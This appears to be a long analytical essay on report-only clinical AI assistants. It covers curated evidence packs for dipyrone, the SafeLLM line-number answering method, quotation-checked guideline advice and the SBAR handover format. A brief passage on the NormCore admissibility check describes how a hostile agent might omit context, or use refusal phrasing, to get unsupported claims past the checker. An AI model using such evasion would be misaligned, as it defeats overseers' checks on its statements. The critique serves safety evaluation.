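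| Warning | Directive | Urges caution under certain conditions |
| Precaution | Directive | Recommends monitoring or adjusted use |
| Special population | Assertive and directive | Qualifies the medicine's use for a subgroup |
| Normative silence | Non-commitment | Registers that the official source contains nothing on the question |

The paper's labels are not entirely consistent. Elsewhere it classifies a warning as both assertive and directive, which seems more accurate because a warning usually tells people about a danger and urges them to be careful.

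Normative silence falls outside Searle's five classes. The idea comes from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, in which a set of rules has a gap if it neither permits nor prohibits an action. If no rule forbids giving a medicine to a group of patients, it doesn't follow that any rule allows it, let alone that it's safe. A pack of this type reports that a document, taken as a whole, has such a gap.

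### Two packs for dipyrone

The pack for dipyrone's indication is broadly right. Sanofi-Aventis' *NOVALGINA*, a professional insert for the 1 g effervescent tablet, also gives pain and fever as the uses, but only the pack specifies that the pain must be mild or moderate. The pack covers the 500 mg tablet, whose insert may contain that limit. If it doesn't, someone added the limit while preparing the pack.

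The pack also names only one exception to its answer, hypersensitivity. The contraindications in the Sanofi-Aventis insert include impaired bone marrow, a form of porphyria, and pregnancy. Lector is supposed to put contraindications in separate packs, so a prescriber who saw only the indication pack could think its list of exceptions was complete.

The paper's other example is the question of whether dipyrone is safe for patients with G6PD deficiency, an inherited shortage of an enzyme that protects red blood cells. According to Neves and colleagues, the professional Novalgina insert contains nothing on this, so the pack has the type "normative silence".

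Other dipyrone inserts do list G6PD deficiency as a contraindication, because of the risk of haemolysis, the destruction of red blood cells. They include an insert from Sanofi-Aventis, Opella Healthcare's newer *NOVALGINA* insert for patients, an older Novalgina insert on the website Saúde Direta, and a Bayer insert for another dipyrone product. The January 2026 professional insert for the 500 mg tablet could differ, but it would be odd for that insert alone to omit the contraindication, since the danger comes from dipyrone itself and not from the form of the tablet.

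It seems more likely that somebody missed a line. The section titles in the paper's example are questions, such as "When should I not use this medication?" The patient insert is laid out this way, so the example may also mix up two documents. The silence pack is numbered 39, but the set has only 38 packs, so it may be an illustration that no curator approved.

If a pack like this reached a doctor, it would be a false gap report, with a document number and a hash, about a patient who should not get the medicine. The hash proves only that nobody has altered the file. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) uses the term "semantic laundering" for cases where a weakly supported claim passes through a boundary, such as a software tool, and comes out with the status of a strongly supported one, although nobody has added an observation or a valid inference. A curator who approves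 the model's draft adds real support only if they reread the insert.

Silence packs need more checking than other packs. One section is enough to confirm an indication, but to confirm a silence someone has to read the whole insert and know every name for the disease. The pack format requires only one section as a source, so a silence pack that cited only the section on indications would be valid. Lector's summaries add to the risk because they let people find material without reading the full document, and a summary of ten contraindications may well leave one out.

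Suppose an insert answers a share a of the questions a curator might ask, and a reader misses an existing answer with probability m. The share of recorded silences that are false is then

ma / (ma + 1 − a).

If readers miss 5% of answers and the insert answers 60% of questions, about 7% of the recorded silences are false. If the insert answers 90% of questions, 31% are false, because there are more answers to miss and fewer true silences. A recorded silence is therefore less trustworthy for a well-documented medicine, and Neves and colleagues chose their five medicines partly for their rich documentation. A second reader who made mistakes independently would reduce the 31% to about 2%, but two readers who relied on the same summary would not be independent.

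Inserts can also state that something is unknown. According to the Sanofi-Aventis insert, there are no data on whether dipyrone interferes with laboratory tests. None of the nine types quite fits this statement, which differs from silence because the insert addresses the question. According to the newer Opella Healthcare insert, dipyrone interferes with several tests, including those for creatinine and uric acid. A pack based on the older text would now be wrong, and the dated versions in PATOS would at least help someone notice.

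### Passing on an instruction

Neves and colleagues say that their system "does not decide, does not prescribe, and does not authorize". Yet in their table they class contraindications as directives and describe dosing statements as prescribing conduct. These claims are consistent only if the directives come from someone other than the system.

A sergeant who tells the platoon "The captain wants us to hold the bridge" is reporting an order, whereas a sergeant who shouts "Hold the bridge!" is giving one. The soldiers will probably hold the bridge in either case, but the sergeant's responsibility differs. If the captain didn't want that, the sergeant who reported the order has said something false, while the one who shouted has given a bad order.

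So relaying a directive is not the same as issuing one, provided that the hearer can tell whose directive it is. In Searle's notation, a relayed contraindication would look like

report(directive(p)),

where the report is the system's act and the directive is that of the company or regulator behind the insert. PRISMA has room for only one label. According to the paper, the type determines the force of the Evidence Pack itself, which makes the pack a directive. A second label for the system's own act would remove the contradiction at little cost.

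It would not settle every case. The makers of Novalgina instruct doctors not to give it to people with G6PD deficiency, but a program that flags a particular woman's prescription has also inferred that she has the deficiency. That inference may be trivial if her record contains the words "G6PD deficiency", and much less so if it contains only an old note about anaemia after eating fava beans. Some laws on medical software depend on a similar distinction between informing and recommending.

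In the paper's warfarin example, a doctor orders dipyrone for a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The system shows a pack that rates the interaction as moderate and recommends monitoring the patient's INR, a measure of how fast blood clots. Neves and colleagues give the professional insert as the source, but neither the Sanofi-Aventis insert nor the Opella Healthcare one lists warfarin as an interaction. If the current professional insert doesn't either, the rating and the recommendation came from whoever prepared the pack, and the doctor would be getting the company's advice attributed to an official document. The scenario is hypothetical, and nobody has tested it with a working alert system.

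Even saying that the insert doesn't cover warfarin might require an inference. Opella Healthcare advises caution with medicines that certain liver enzymes break down, but names only some of them. A pharmacologist would need to judge whether warfarin belongs to that class.

### Whose record to report

Neves and colleagues chose dipyrone because countries disagree about it. Brazilians take more than 215 million doses a year. According to the paper, the United States, the United Kingdom and France have banned it because of its association with agranulocytosis, a severe loss of white blood cells that leaves people open to infection. Other European countries allow it. The European Union's product text, published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), sets the adult maximum at 1,000 mg per dose and 4,000 mg a day. Infarmed, the Portuguese regulator, lists many products authorised in Austria.

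Assistants in São Paulo and London could therefore give a traveller opposite answers while each faithfully reporting the local record. "Dipyrone is approved for pain and fever" is too vague to count as a proper report, which must name at least the regulator and the date, as in "The insert registered with Anvisa, dated 16 January 2026, gives pain and fever as the approved uses."

Someone still has to choose which record to use, and that choice is a judgement about authority. PRISMA's builders openly choose the Brazilian record and support their choice with Brazilian safety data. In one study they cite, none of 384,668 patients developed agranulocytosis. That result is still compatible with a rate of up to about 8 per million, because a study that finds no cases among n patients cannot rule out rates below about 3/n. The study may still be a good reason to trust Anvisa's decision, but weighing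 such evidence goes well beyond reporting a record.

The Evidence Pack has a field for disagreements between sources, where the foreign bans would naturally go. However, PATOS collects Brazilian documents, so the disagreement that led the authors to choose dipyrone would not appear there unless a curator added foreign records.

### How much of it exists

All five authors work with Pharmdata, the startup in Porto Alegre that is building and funding the system. They report that PATOS is running, and put its size at over 16,000 documents in the paper's abstract and over 17,000 elsewhere in the paper. Lector is partly built. Curators have accepted 37 packs and rejected one, across five medicines. PRISMA is a prototype whose screens are not yet fully connected to their data. The sample view for people who administer dipyrone contains identifiers and synonyms for the substance, but not the preparation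 instructions specified in the design.

Human curation is the main safeguard and also the bottleneck. One pack of each type for five medicines would come to 45 packs, and some types need far more than one pack per medicine. For interactions, a thousand medicines form 499,500 pairs, and a curator spending ten minutes on each pair would need about 83,000 hours. Neves and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose starting with the most important medicines.

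Meanwhile, most questions will have no pack. The right reply to those is "No curator has examined this question", not a normative silence.

The paper proposes five criteria but contains no evaluation with users. Neves and colleagues think the dipyrone example offers preliminary evidence on four of the criteria. These mostly concern whether someone can trace a statement back to its source, and none tests what a nurse would do after reading one. A trial they cite suggests why this matters. Language models on their own identified 94.9% of medical conditions correctly, but among 1,298 participants, those who used the models did worse than the control group. Neves and colleagues also warn that professionals may trust a pack too readily because it looks authoritative. A silence pack probably most needs testing, since most nurses will not have met the phrase "normative silence".

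### Checking finished statements instead

PRISMA controls what goes into the store, whereas *Normative Admissibility Framework for Agent Speech Acts* (Romanchuk, 2026) proposes checking each statement after a software agent has produced it. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a January 2026 working paper that one independent researcher submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It is not a standard, and it was due to expire in July 2026. Docs.rs' *NormCore (Rust)* describes a program that implements the proposal. The program tests whether an agent was "allowed to speak in this form", given what it had observed, but does not judge whether the statement is true.

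The program first checks that the statement has a subject and a predicate. It then assigns the statement one of four forms by searching for set phrases in a fixed order. "Cannot determine" marks a refusal, "should" or "recommend" an assertive statement, "if" or "depends on" a conditional one, and "has status" a descriptive one. A statement with none of these phrases counts as assertive, so an agent can't escape the rule by being vague. The program considers only the opening sentence or paragraph.

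Next, the program sorts the agent's evidence into facts, such as database records, and context, such as the user's aims and circumstances. It rates each as strong or weak. Text that a model generated does not become strong by passing through a tool, which is a rule against semantic laundering. The ratings determine which forms the agent may use:

| Evidence | Permitted forms |
|---|---|
| Strong facts, with strong context or none | Assertive, conditional, refusal |
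| Strong facts, weak context | Conditional, refusal |
| Weak facts, with or without context | Conditional, refusal |
| Context only, or nothing | Refusal |

Finally, the program compares the form with the permission. A refusal always passes, and an assertive statement fails if the evidence does not permit it. A conditional statement passes if it states its conditions, and a descriptive one passes if there is factual evidence. The program labels anything it cannot settle "underdetermined".

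In an example from Romanchuk, an agent has solid data about a project but has only guessed what the user wants. "Task X should be prioritized" fails, but "If revenue impact is critical, Task X should be prioritized" passes. Under the draft's search order, however, the conditional sentence ought to fail too, because the program checks for "should" before "if". This error would matter in a pharmacy, where "If you have G6PD deficiency, you should avoid dipyrone" is one of the most useful things an assistant could tell a customer.

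A more serious weakness is that the rule doesn't require the evidence to support the statement. Suppose the agent's only evidence is the Sanofi-Aventis insert, which counts as a strong fact because it was retrieved from a database. The agent may then assert "Dipyrone is safe for people with G6PD deficiency", although the insert contradicts it. If the agent also had a guess about the patient's health, the same assertion would be inadmissible, so an agent that knows less about the patient may assert more. Romanchuk lists leaving out context as a trick that a hostile agent might try, but in a pharmacy or a café, context is often missing even when no one is being deceptive.

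The fixed phrases also let unsupported claims through. "I cannot determine the best dose, but dipyrone is safe for you" contains the words of a refusal, so it passes the check regardless of the evidence. Romanchuk acknowledges that the check guarantees neither truth nor the absence of invented content. Unlike PRISMA, the check can handle any sentence on any subject, because it doesn't need a curator to prepare an answer. But PRISMA's Evidence Pack ties each answer to a passage that a person is supposed to have read, which matters more where a mistake could kill someone.

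### A pharmacy system that may conclude

By contrast, the prototype that Sabel, Wingren and colleagues (2026) built in *Medication counseling with large language models* is allowed to tell customers which emergency contraceptive pills, if any, they can take. It does so at the end of a counseling conversation. People in Finland can buy these pills without a prescription, but pharmacies must give extra advice about them.

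PRISMA uses three language-model agents. The first talks to the customer, following a written specification that gives each step a goal, a risk rating from 1 to 5 and a rule for checking that the step succeeded. The second turns the customer's allergies, illnesses and medicines into terms from a table of contraindications, and the third looks up which pills those terms rule out.

Matching customers' words to the table was difficult. When the table contained several similar entries, such as potato starch and corn starch, the model would pick the first, pick none or search for the customer's own word. Sabel and colleagues added a tool that returns all the close matches, so the system can ask the customer which one applies. Some entries, such as "Asthma (if glucocorticoids)", also depend on a detail that few customers would think to mention, in this case which kind of asthma medicine they use.

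A report-only assistant could ask the same questions, but it would struggle with the entry for severe malabsorption disorder. A customer with coeliac disease might hear the entry read out and not realise that it applies to them. The Finnish system has a tool that infers the connection. A developer could keep the restriction and still help this customer if a pharmacist approved a list of the diseases that belong under each entry. The link would then be part of the record, and the assistant could report it.

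Sabel and colleagues call their system a proof of concept and have not yet evaluated it. During development it sometimes gave confident but wrong replies, and it could skip a step when the conversation departed from the specification. Neves and colleagues cite the project as outside confirmation that pharmacies need an architecture like their own. This is weak confirmation, because one team's choice of controls doesn't show whether those controls made anyone safer.

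Sabel and colleagues also suggest giving a summary of the conversation to the pharmacist at the checkout desk, who can confirm the recommendation before the sale. The assistant would then not need to recommend anything. It could collect the customer's answers and report the entries they matched, and the pharmacist could decide. This would work poorly when no pharmacist is on duty, because the customer would have to wait for a decision and emergency contraception becomes less effective with delay.

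## Hospital guidelines: answering only with copied lines

Curators must approve every PRISMA statement before anyone can use it, but hospitals already have a large stock of approved text in their clinical guidelines. These tell staff how to diagnose and treat common conditions, and doctors often consult them in a hurry. *SafeLLM*, a June 2026 study led by researchers at University College London, tests ways of answering doctors' questions from these guidelines. In its main method, the model chooses lines of guideline text, and the doctor sees nothing that the model wrote.

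### From a question to line numbers

This extract is invented, and so is the drug:

| Line | Guideline text |
|---|---|
| 12 | Start drug Q at 500 mg twice a day. |
| 13 | If eGFR is below 30, give 250 mg once a day instead. |
| 14 | Continue for five days. |

The eGFR is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, and a value that stays below 30 means severe kidney disease.

Suppose a doctor asks what dose of drug Q to start with. The model first receives a list of the hospital's guidelines and picks one. A program numbers the lines of that guideline and passes them to the model with the question. If the model returns "12, 13, 14", the program shows the doctor those three lines from the stored guideline.

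Because only line numbers get through, the model cannot alter a dose or add a drug. It can still get a digit of a line number wrong, which brings up a genuine line about something else. A doctor is more likely to notice an irrelevant line than a plausible wrong dose, such as the 50 mg that a model might write instead of 500 mg by dropping one character.

A model that copies the words itself can still change them. *Verifiable by Construction*, a September 2026 study from Johns Hopkins University, measured how well 14 models followed an instruction to quote exactly. The share of quotations that matched the guideline character for character ranged from 44.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A program that accepted only exact quotations would reject more than half of Claude Haiku 4.5's, many for trivial formatting differences.

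Fetching text by reference is an older idea than *SafeLLM*. In Yeung's *Deterministic Quoting*, the model writes a commentary and cites passages by a reference code, and a program inserts each passage in a blue box. In a test with 60 cases, every boxed passage was genuine, but the quoted material was relevant only 92% of the time. Willison (2024) welcomed the technique in a blog post but noted that the model might still pick misleading quotes.

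The guarantee also covers only the stored text, which can differ from the guideline. The *SafeLLM* researchers extracted the text from PDF files and cleaned it by hand, and they did not test tables or flowcharts. One answer about when a patient with a kidney stone can go home lacked the criterion for the stone's size and position because the guideline gives it in a table.

### Four ways of choosing the text

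*SafeLLM* compares returning line numbers with three other methods. In the simplest, the model copies the relevant lines. In the "Safety" method, it copies the smallest set of sentences that answers the question and labels each one as answering the question, adding a required detail or being critical to safety. In the two-stage "JuniorDoc" method, the model first drafts an answer from memory, as a busy junior doctor might, then copies guideline sentences that support, extend or correct the draft. None of the three guarantees that the copied text matches the guideline word for word, though JuniorDoc could if its second stage returned line numbers.

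The researchers used three sets of questions:

- Two of the researchers wrote 96 short questions about acute care at University College London Hospital (UCLH), where the guidelines average about 750 words. They built the reference answers from guideline lines.
- Another 50 questions came from Somerset NHS Foundation Trust and mostly concern complications of cancer and its treatment. The guidelines average about 3,150 words, and clinicians wrote the reference answers in their own words.
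- GPT-4o mini generated 500 questions, each describing a patient, from guidelines by NICE, which issues national guidance. These average about 5,200 words. Human experts reviewed the questions.

The main measure is term recall, the share of medical terms in the reference answer that also appear in the assistant's answer. The average answer length is in brackets.

| Guidelines and model | Copying | Line numbers | JuniorDoc | Safety |
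|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLH, gpt-oss-120b | 85% (45 words) | 95% (109) | 88% (118) | 82% (45) |
| UCLH, Qwen 32B | 83% (40) | 91% (94) | 84% (146) | 77% (39) |
| Somerset, gpt-oss-120b | 52% (41) | 55% (147) | 62% (223) | 50% (35) |
| NICE, DeepSeek-V3 | 90% (66) | 91% (223) | 96% (147) | 91% (78) |
| NICE, GPT-5 mini | 92% (69) | 94% (441) | 97% (193) | 96% (91) |
| NICE, Qwen3-235B | 85% (46) | 85% (225) | 95% (96) | 83% (66) |

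Line numbers did best on the short UCLH guidelines and JuniorDoc on the longer ones, perhaps because a draft gives the model something specific to look for in a long document. The Somerset figures are low for every method, probably in part because a correct line can use different terms from the clinician's.

An assistant could score 100% recall by printing the entire guideline, and GPT-5 mini's answers were long too. Its line-number answers to the NICE questions averaged 441 words, while the reference answers averaged 28. When a program first cut each NICE guideline to about 800 words, line numbers had the highest term recall of the four methods. That recall was only 72–73%, compared with 85–94% with the full text, evidently because the cuts had removed many of the relevant passages.

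The comparison also does not isolate the effect of line numbers. The line-number and JuniorDoc prompts call for as much relevant text as possible, whereas the copying prompt favors the minimum and the Safety prompt requires the smallest possible set. A model that returns more text will usually miss less. Testing whether line numbers improve recall would require giving the copying prompt the same instruction to include every line that might be relevant. The guarantee about wording would hold whatever the result of that test.

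Three clinicians from the research team also compared gpt-oss-120b's answers to the 96 UCLH questions with the guidelines. They rated 60 of the line-number answers "just right". Another 28 contained too much and eight had minor omissions, but none had a major one. With the Safety method, 49 answers were just right, 18 had minor omissions and 16 had major ones. In an example about pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, the Safety answer gave the main drugs but left out the stomach-protecting medicine and cardiology follow-up that the guideline also includes. The prompt included instructions to select safety-critical sentences and to keep the set as small as possible, and the second instruction seems to have outweighed the first.

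No major omissions in 96 answers is a good result, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The clinicians also rated four of the line-number answers irrelevant. An irrelevant answer presumably leaves out what the doctor needed, so they may have counted these four as additions rather than omissions. Their ratings involved a fair amount of judgement. On 12 questions that all three rated, they all agreed about relevance three times and about completeness six times.

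### An accurate answer with a line missing

Now suppose the model answers the question about drug Q with "12, 14". The doctor reads, "Start drug Q at 500 mg twice a day. Continue for five days." Every word comes from the guideline, so the answer meets the formal definition of a permitted output. But a patient with severe kidney disease would get 1,000 mg a day instead of 250 mg, which is four times the right dose.

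The doctor asked for a dose and got one without conditions. By Grice's maxim of quantity, the doctor can reasonably infer that the guideline sets no conditions. The model has conveyed something false using only copied lines, because the line-number method leaves it to judge which lines are relevant.

The mistake would barely lower term recall. If the reference answer contains 20 medical terms and the assistant's answer lacks only "eGFR", term recall is 95%, the same as the best UCLH score.

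People also find this kind of judgement hard. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built a copy-only assistant for research papers and marked by hand which text answered each query, a task they describe as difficult and subjective. For one query, they kept a single sentence from a 4,700-character passage but about three-quarters of another passage. The best model scored 53.6 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision (how much of the chosen text is relevant) with recall (how much of the relevant text is chosen). Research papers are probably harder to excerpt than a dosing protocol, and the benchmark has only 100 pairs of queries and passages.

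*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer case, a competition entry that picks out the sentences in a patient's hospital notes needed to answer the patient's question. The system came third and found 67% of the sentences marked as essential in the organisers' annotations. Like JuniorDoc, it drafts answers first. It then counts a sentence as essential only if the drafts would lose support without it, so it would treat line 13 as inessential whenever the drafts overlooked kidney disease. JuniorDoc is safer in this respect because its second stage also looks for sentences that correct the draft.

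Copied text can mislead in other ways. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people check 1,600 news summaries that older programs had assembled entirely from copied text, and found a misleading or potentially confusing problem in 30% of them. One summary of an article about Everest placed "More than 200 climbers have died" just before "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the top. More often, it was unclear what a word such as "he" or "this" referred to. A guideline line that begins "In these patients" has the same problem when it appears alone. *Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot of the line-number method, put the section title in front of every line, which should help.

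Omissions may well be a bigger danger than inventions. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested medical advice from AI systems and found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Most were omissions. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harm from omissions and harm from wrongly included content. Average scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 for omissions and were at most 0.61 for wrongly included content. These models wrote freely, so the figures do not carry over directly to copied answers, but they suggest that a ban on invented text addresses the less common kind of serious error.

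A hospital could reduce the risk by having a clinician mark which lines depend on each other. If line 12 depended on line 13, the program would add line 13 whenever the model chose line 12. The UCLH guidelines in the study have 1,824 lines, so at a minute per line, the marking would take about 30 hours. The clinician would have to make the same judgement of relevance as the model, but could do it once, without a patient waiting. It would take less work to highlight the chosen lines within the guideline, so that the doctor can see what comes next.

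Neither measure helps when the hospital has no guideline on the subject. If no topic on the list fits, the model must pick the closest one, and the next prompt requires line numbers, with no option to decline. The assistant can therefore answer a question about one disease with genuine lines about another, when it should give a gap report. The *SafeLLM* tests could not show how often this would happen, because the researchers based the questions on guidelines they had.

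### Advice with quotations attached

In *Verifiable by Construction*, the models write advice in their own words and attach a quotation to each claim so that the reader can check it immediately. GPT-4o mini generated 222 questions from four American guidelines on diabetes and preventing heart disease, including high blood pressure and cholesterol. Each question concerned a fact, a described patient, or how to discuss a treatment. All 14 models, from six companies, received the same guideline sections for each question and had to answer in two or three short sentences.

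A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline, allowing for ellipses and small formatting differences. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then judged whether the genuine quotations supported every point of the claim. The table gives the results for seven of the models. For the last column, the researchers changed one instruction to ask for a passage that supports every point instead of a short passage.

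| Model | Quotations that match exactly | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported | Fully supported, changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.4% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% |
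| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 8.3% |

Most models quoted accurately, but their quotations often supported only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5, for example, advised that a pregnant woman should take low-dose aspirin daily from 12 weeks. Its quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but left out when to start. Longer sentences had more unsupported details, which explains some but not all of the gap between models.

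When the researchers had a model search the same guideline sections again, it found support for most of the extra details, which raised the figure for Claude Opus 5 from 37.1% to 85.1%. So the models were mostly attaching too little evidence, not making things up. That is reassuring about the advice, but a busy reader who sees a genuine quotation after a sentence may still wrongly assume that it supports the whole sentence.

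The percentages also depend on the judge. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases, and their labels matched DeepSeek V4 Flash's about nine times in ten. Grok 4.3 was stricter. Of GPT-5 mini's claims that had a genuine quotation, Grok rated 66% as fully supported, while DeepSeek rated 79% that way.

An answer made only of quotations cannot contain unsupported details added by the model, but the doctor has to apply the text to the patient. Free-form advice with quotations can combine several passages, fit them to a 62-year-old woman with diabetes and suggest how to explain a treatment to her. A quoted line can do this only if the guideline's author foresaw the question. Such advice also goes well beyond what a report-only assistant may do.

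Neither design's checks would catch the missing kidney line. If a model advised "Start drug Q at 500 mg twice a day" and quoted line 12, the judge would presumably count the claim as fully supported, because it sees only the question, the claim and the quotation. A quotation that replaced line 13 with an ellipsis would also pass as genuine. The Johns Hopkins prompt gives the models a fixed sentence to use when the guidelines contain no answer. But the researchers designed the questions to be answerable, so the study doesn't show whether models use that sentence when they should.

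### Who can use professional text

Ive and colleagues tried the line-number method with seven doctors, each one to four years out of medical school, using a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) and guidelines on six conditions. Searching the hospital intranet took the doctors about 90 seconds on average, compared with 34 seconds using the assistant. In an automatic test, the assistant found all the relevant lines, but only 43% of the lines it returned were relevant, and only 10% were for a hot, swollen joint. Ive and colleagues consider this acceptable because clinicians can filter out what they don't need. A doctor may also notice when something is missing, since anyone who prescribes regularly knows to ask about kidney function, but this safeguard is weaker at the end of a night shift. The doctors recorded one major omission in 39 ratings, although the automatic test had found none.

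The doctors also wanted to know why the model had chosen particular lines. The researchers had a related model write out its reasoning, and two of the doctors rated 72% of 18 samples of it as very good. But this model had not chosen the lines, so its reasoning could not show why the first model chose them. Showing such explanations would also mean that doctors were again reading a model's own wording rather than only copied lines.

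Copied lines are much less useful to patients. *SafeLLM*'s paraphrase of the pericarditis guideline includes "Colchicine 500 µg BD (or OD if <75 kg)". A doctor knows that BD means twice a day and OD once a day, but a patient may know "OD" only as short for overdose. The line is an instruction to a prescriber, but a patient who has colchicine at home could read it as an instruction to take it. Medical records are no easier for patients. *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) points out that clinical notes are dense, fragmented and full of technical language. Patients have much the same difficulty when they read test results that no one has explained to them yet.

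Letting the model rewrite the text for patients would give up the guarantee about wording, and the result might still be hard to read. Arvan and colleagues compared their system's answers to 20 patients' questions with clinicians' answers. The clinicians' answers were at a US grade 10 or 11 reading level, and the system's were about three grades harder. An extra rewriting step closed less than half of the gap.

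The line-number method offers a way around this, because the program can fetch any text that has a number. A clinician could write a plain-language version of each line in advance, and the program could show that version to patients and the original to doctors. Someone would have to update both versions whenever the guideline changed, and the kidney exception would need a plain-language version that tells patients how to find out whether it applies to them.

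## Clinical handover: why SBAR and I-PASS require a judgement

Nurses have long worked under a limit much like that of a report-only assistant, and many hospitals now train them to go beyond it. In a handover, nurses and doctors pass on information about a patient over the phone or at a change of shift. Two widely used handover methods, SBAR and I-PASS, require the speaker to give their judgement of the facts. Some hospitals now have language models draft handovers, but most of the evidence comes from conversations between staff.

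### From a submarine to the maternity ward

SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. As an ensign on a US Navy nuclear submarine, Doug Bonacum briefed the captain this way after his night shift about any dangers that might be developing. The format let a junior officer say what he thought and what he would do about it. Bonacum later worked on safety at Kaiser Permanente, a large American non-profit health system, where he and two colleagues adapted the format for nurses and doctors.

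Leonard, Graham and Bonacum (2004) report in *The human factor* that nurses often recalled being told in training that they "don't make diagnoses". They therefore phoned doctors with long descriptions, while the doctors waited impatiently to find out what the nurses wanted. Leonard and colleagues wanted to solve the problem of this indirect style, which they call "hint and hope", in which the nurse reports the facts, hopes that the doctor will draw the right conclusion, and avoids seeming to overstep.

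The rule against diagnosing has a sensible purpose, as does a ban on calling a dish safe. But on hospital wards, the rule discouraged the person nearest the patient from saying that something was wrong.

### The four elements as speech acts

| Element | Question it answers | Speech act | May a report-only assistant perform it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | What is going on with the patient? | Report or assertion | Only if someone has entered it in the record |
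| Background | What is the clinical context? | Report | Yes |
| Assessment | What do I think the problem is? | Inference | No |
| Recommendation | What would I do to correct it? | Directive | No |

In an example from Leonard and colleagues, a nurse phones a doctor about a man with chronic lung disease who is struggling to breathe. She can't hear breath sounds on the right side of his chest and thinks he has a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung. She tells the doctor to see him right now and says that he needs a chest tube. A report-only assistant would omit both her conclusion and the missing breath sounds, because she has only just observed them and they aren't in the record yet.

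Leonard and colleagues think the format also improves nurses' reasoning, because a nurse who has to give an assessment must form one before picking up the phone. They accept that the assessment may be wrong.

Kaiser Permanente's maternity teams let a nurse or midwife give a directive without any assessment. If she says "I need you now", the doctor comes every time, and they discuss whether the call was necessary later. Leonard and colleagues defend this by pointing out that experienced staff often sense that a patient is in trouble before they can say why. They cite an Australian study in which emergency teams cut cardiac arrests in hospital by 65%. The leading criterion for calling those teams was "a staff member is worried about the patient".

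### One call, made twice

Suppose a nurse called Priya phones the on-call doctor at 2 a.m. In the first version of the call, she gives only facts.

> "Hello, it's Priya on Ward 6, about Mrs Hale in bed 4. She's 71 and had part of her bowel removed on Monday. Her temperature is 38.4. Her heart rate was 88 at ten o'clock and it's 118 now. Her blood pressure has gone from 128 over 74 to 94 over 56, and she's passed 40 ml of urine in the last three hours."

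In the second version, she uses all of SBAR.

> "It's Priya on Ward 6. Mrs Hale in bed 4 is getting worse quickly, and her blood pressure is down to 94 over 56. She's 71 and had part of her bowel removed on Monday. Since ten o'clock her heart rate has gone from 88 to 118. She has a temperature of 38.4 and she's hardly passing urine. I think she has sepsis, maybe because the join in her bowel is leaking. I need you to come and see her now."

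Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the first call contains the evidence for it. A doctor who has just woken up might still fix on the temperature and suggest paracetamol. The doctor could also reason, by Grice's maxim of quantity, that a nurse who thought her patient was in danger would have said so. Leaving out the assessment can therefore imply that there is no emergency, just as diners can take a missing allergen label to mean the food is free of the allergen.

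The second call exposes Priya to more criticism. If Mrs Hale turns out to have a minor infection, the doctor will have got out of bed for little reason and can ask Priya why she thought it was sepsis. The risk of such criticism helps explain why nurses hint.

Simulated calls suggest that doctors often don't draw the conclusion themselves. In *Errors in after-hours phone consultations*, Joffe, Turley and colleagues had nurses in Houston study patients' records and then phone doctors for instructions. In 93 of the 108 calls, the record contained a specific finding that explained the problem, such as a very low sodium level in a confused patient. The doctor learned of the finding in 31 of those calls and acted on it in 15. When the nurse didn't mention it, doctors rarely (12% of the time) asked a question that might have revealed it.

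Joffe and colleagues counted a single relevant order as acting on the finding, which is a lenient standard. The cases were moderately difficult and the nurses had no real patient to look at, so actual calls may go better. However, the doctors in the study were not short of sleep, which may have helped them. The experiment did not compare calls with and without a stated assessment, so it shows the weakness of relying on facts alone but not how much an assessment would help.

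### What the studies of SBAR found

*Evaluation of a problem-specific SBAR tool* (Joffe, Turley and colleagues, 2013) reports that nurses in Houston conveyed the key finding in 14% of calls with an SBAR form and 31% of calls without one. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but it gives no sign that the form helped. A form can remind a nurse to give background, but she still has to recognise which facts in a long record matter. The same difficulty arises when a model chooses lines from a guideline.

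Results from studies of real patients are more favourable but uncertain. *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety* (Müller, Jürgens and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 11 studies, eight of which only compared outcomes before and after staff started using SBAR. Of 26 patient outcomes, eight improved significantly and six did not change significantly. Another 11 appeared to improve, but the studies reported no statistical test for them, and one appeared to get worse. The review rated nine of the studies as weak.

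They found the best evidence in phone calls from nurses to doctors. At one hospital where nurses began using SBAR to report deteriorating patients, unexpected deaths fell from 0.99 to 0.34 per 1,000 admissions, while admissions to intensive care rose from 13.1 to 14.8. This is consistent with doctors reaching patients earlier and moving them before they collapsed, but the study had no control group, so something else at the hospital may have caused the change. A randomised trial in nursing homes found that SBAR calls slightly improved control of patients' warfarin treatment but did not significantly reduce harm from it.

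McCarthy, Motala and colleagues reviewed later evidence in *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (2025) and concluded, with low certainty, that SBAR probably makes patients safer. Staff may not use it fully, however. In an earlier review that they discuss, adherence to SBAR improved greatly only in classrooms.

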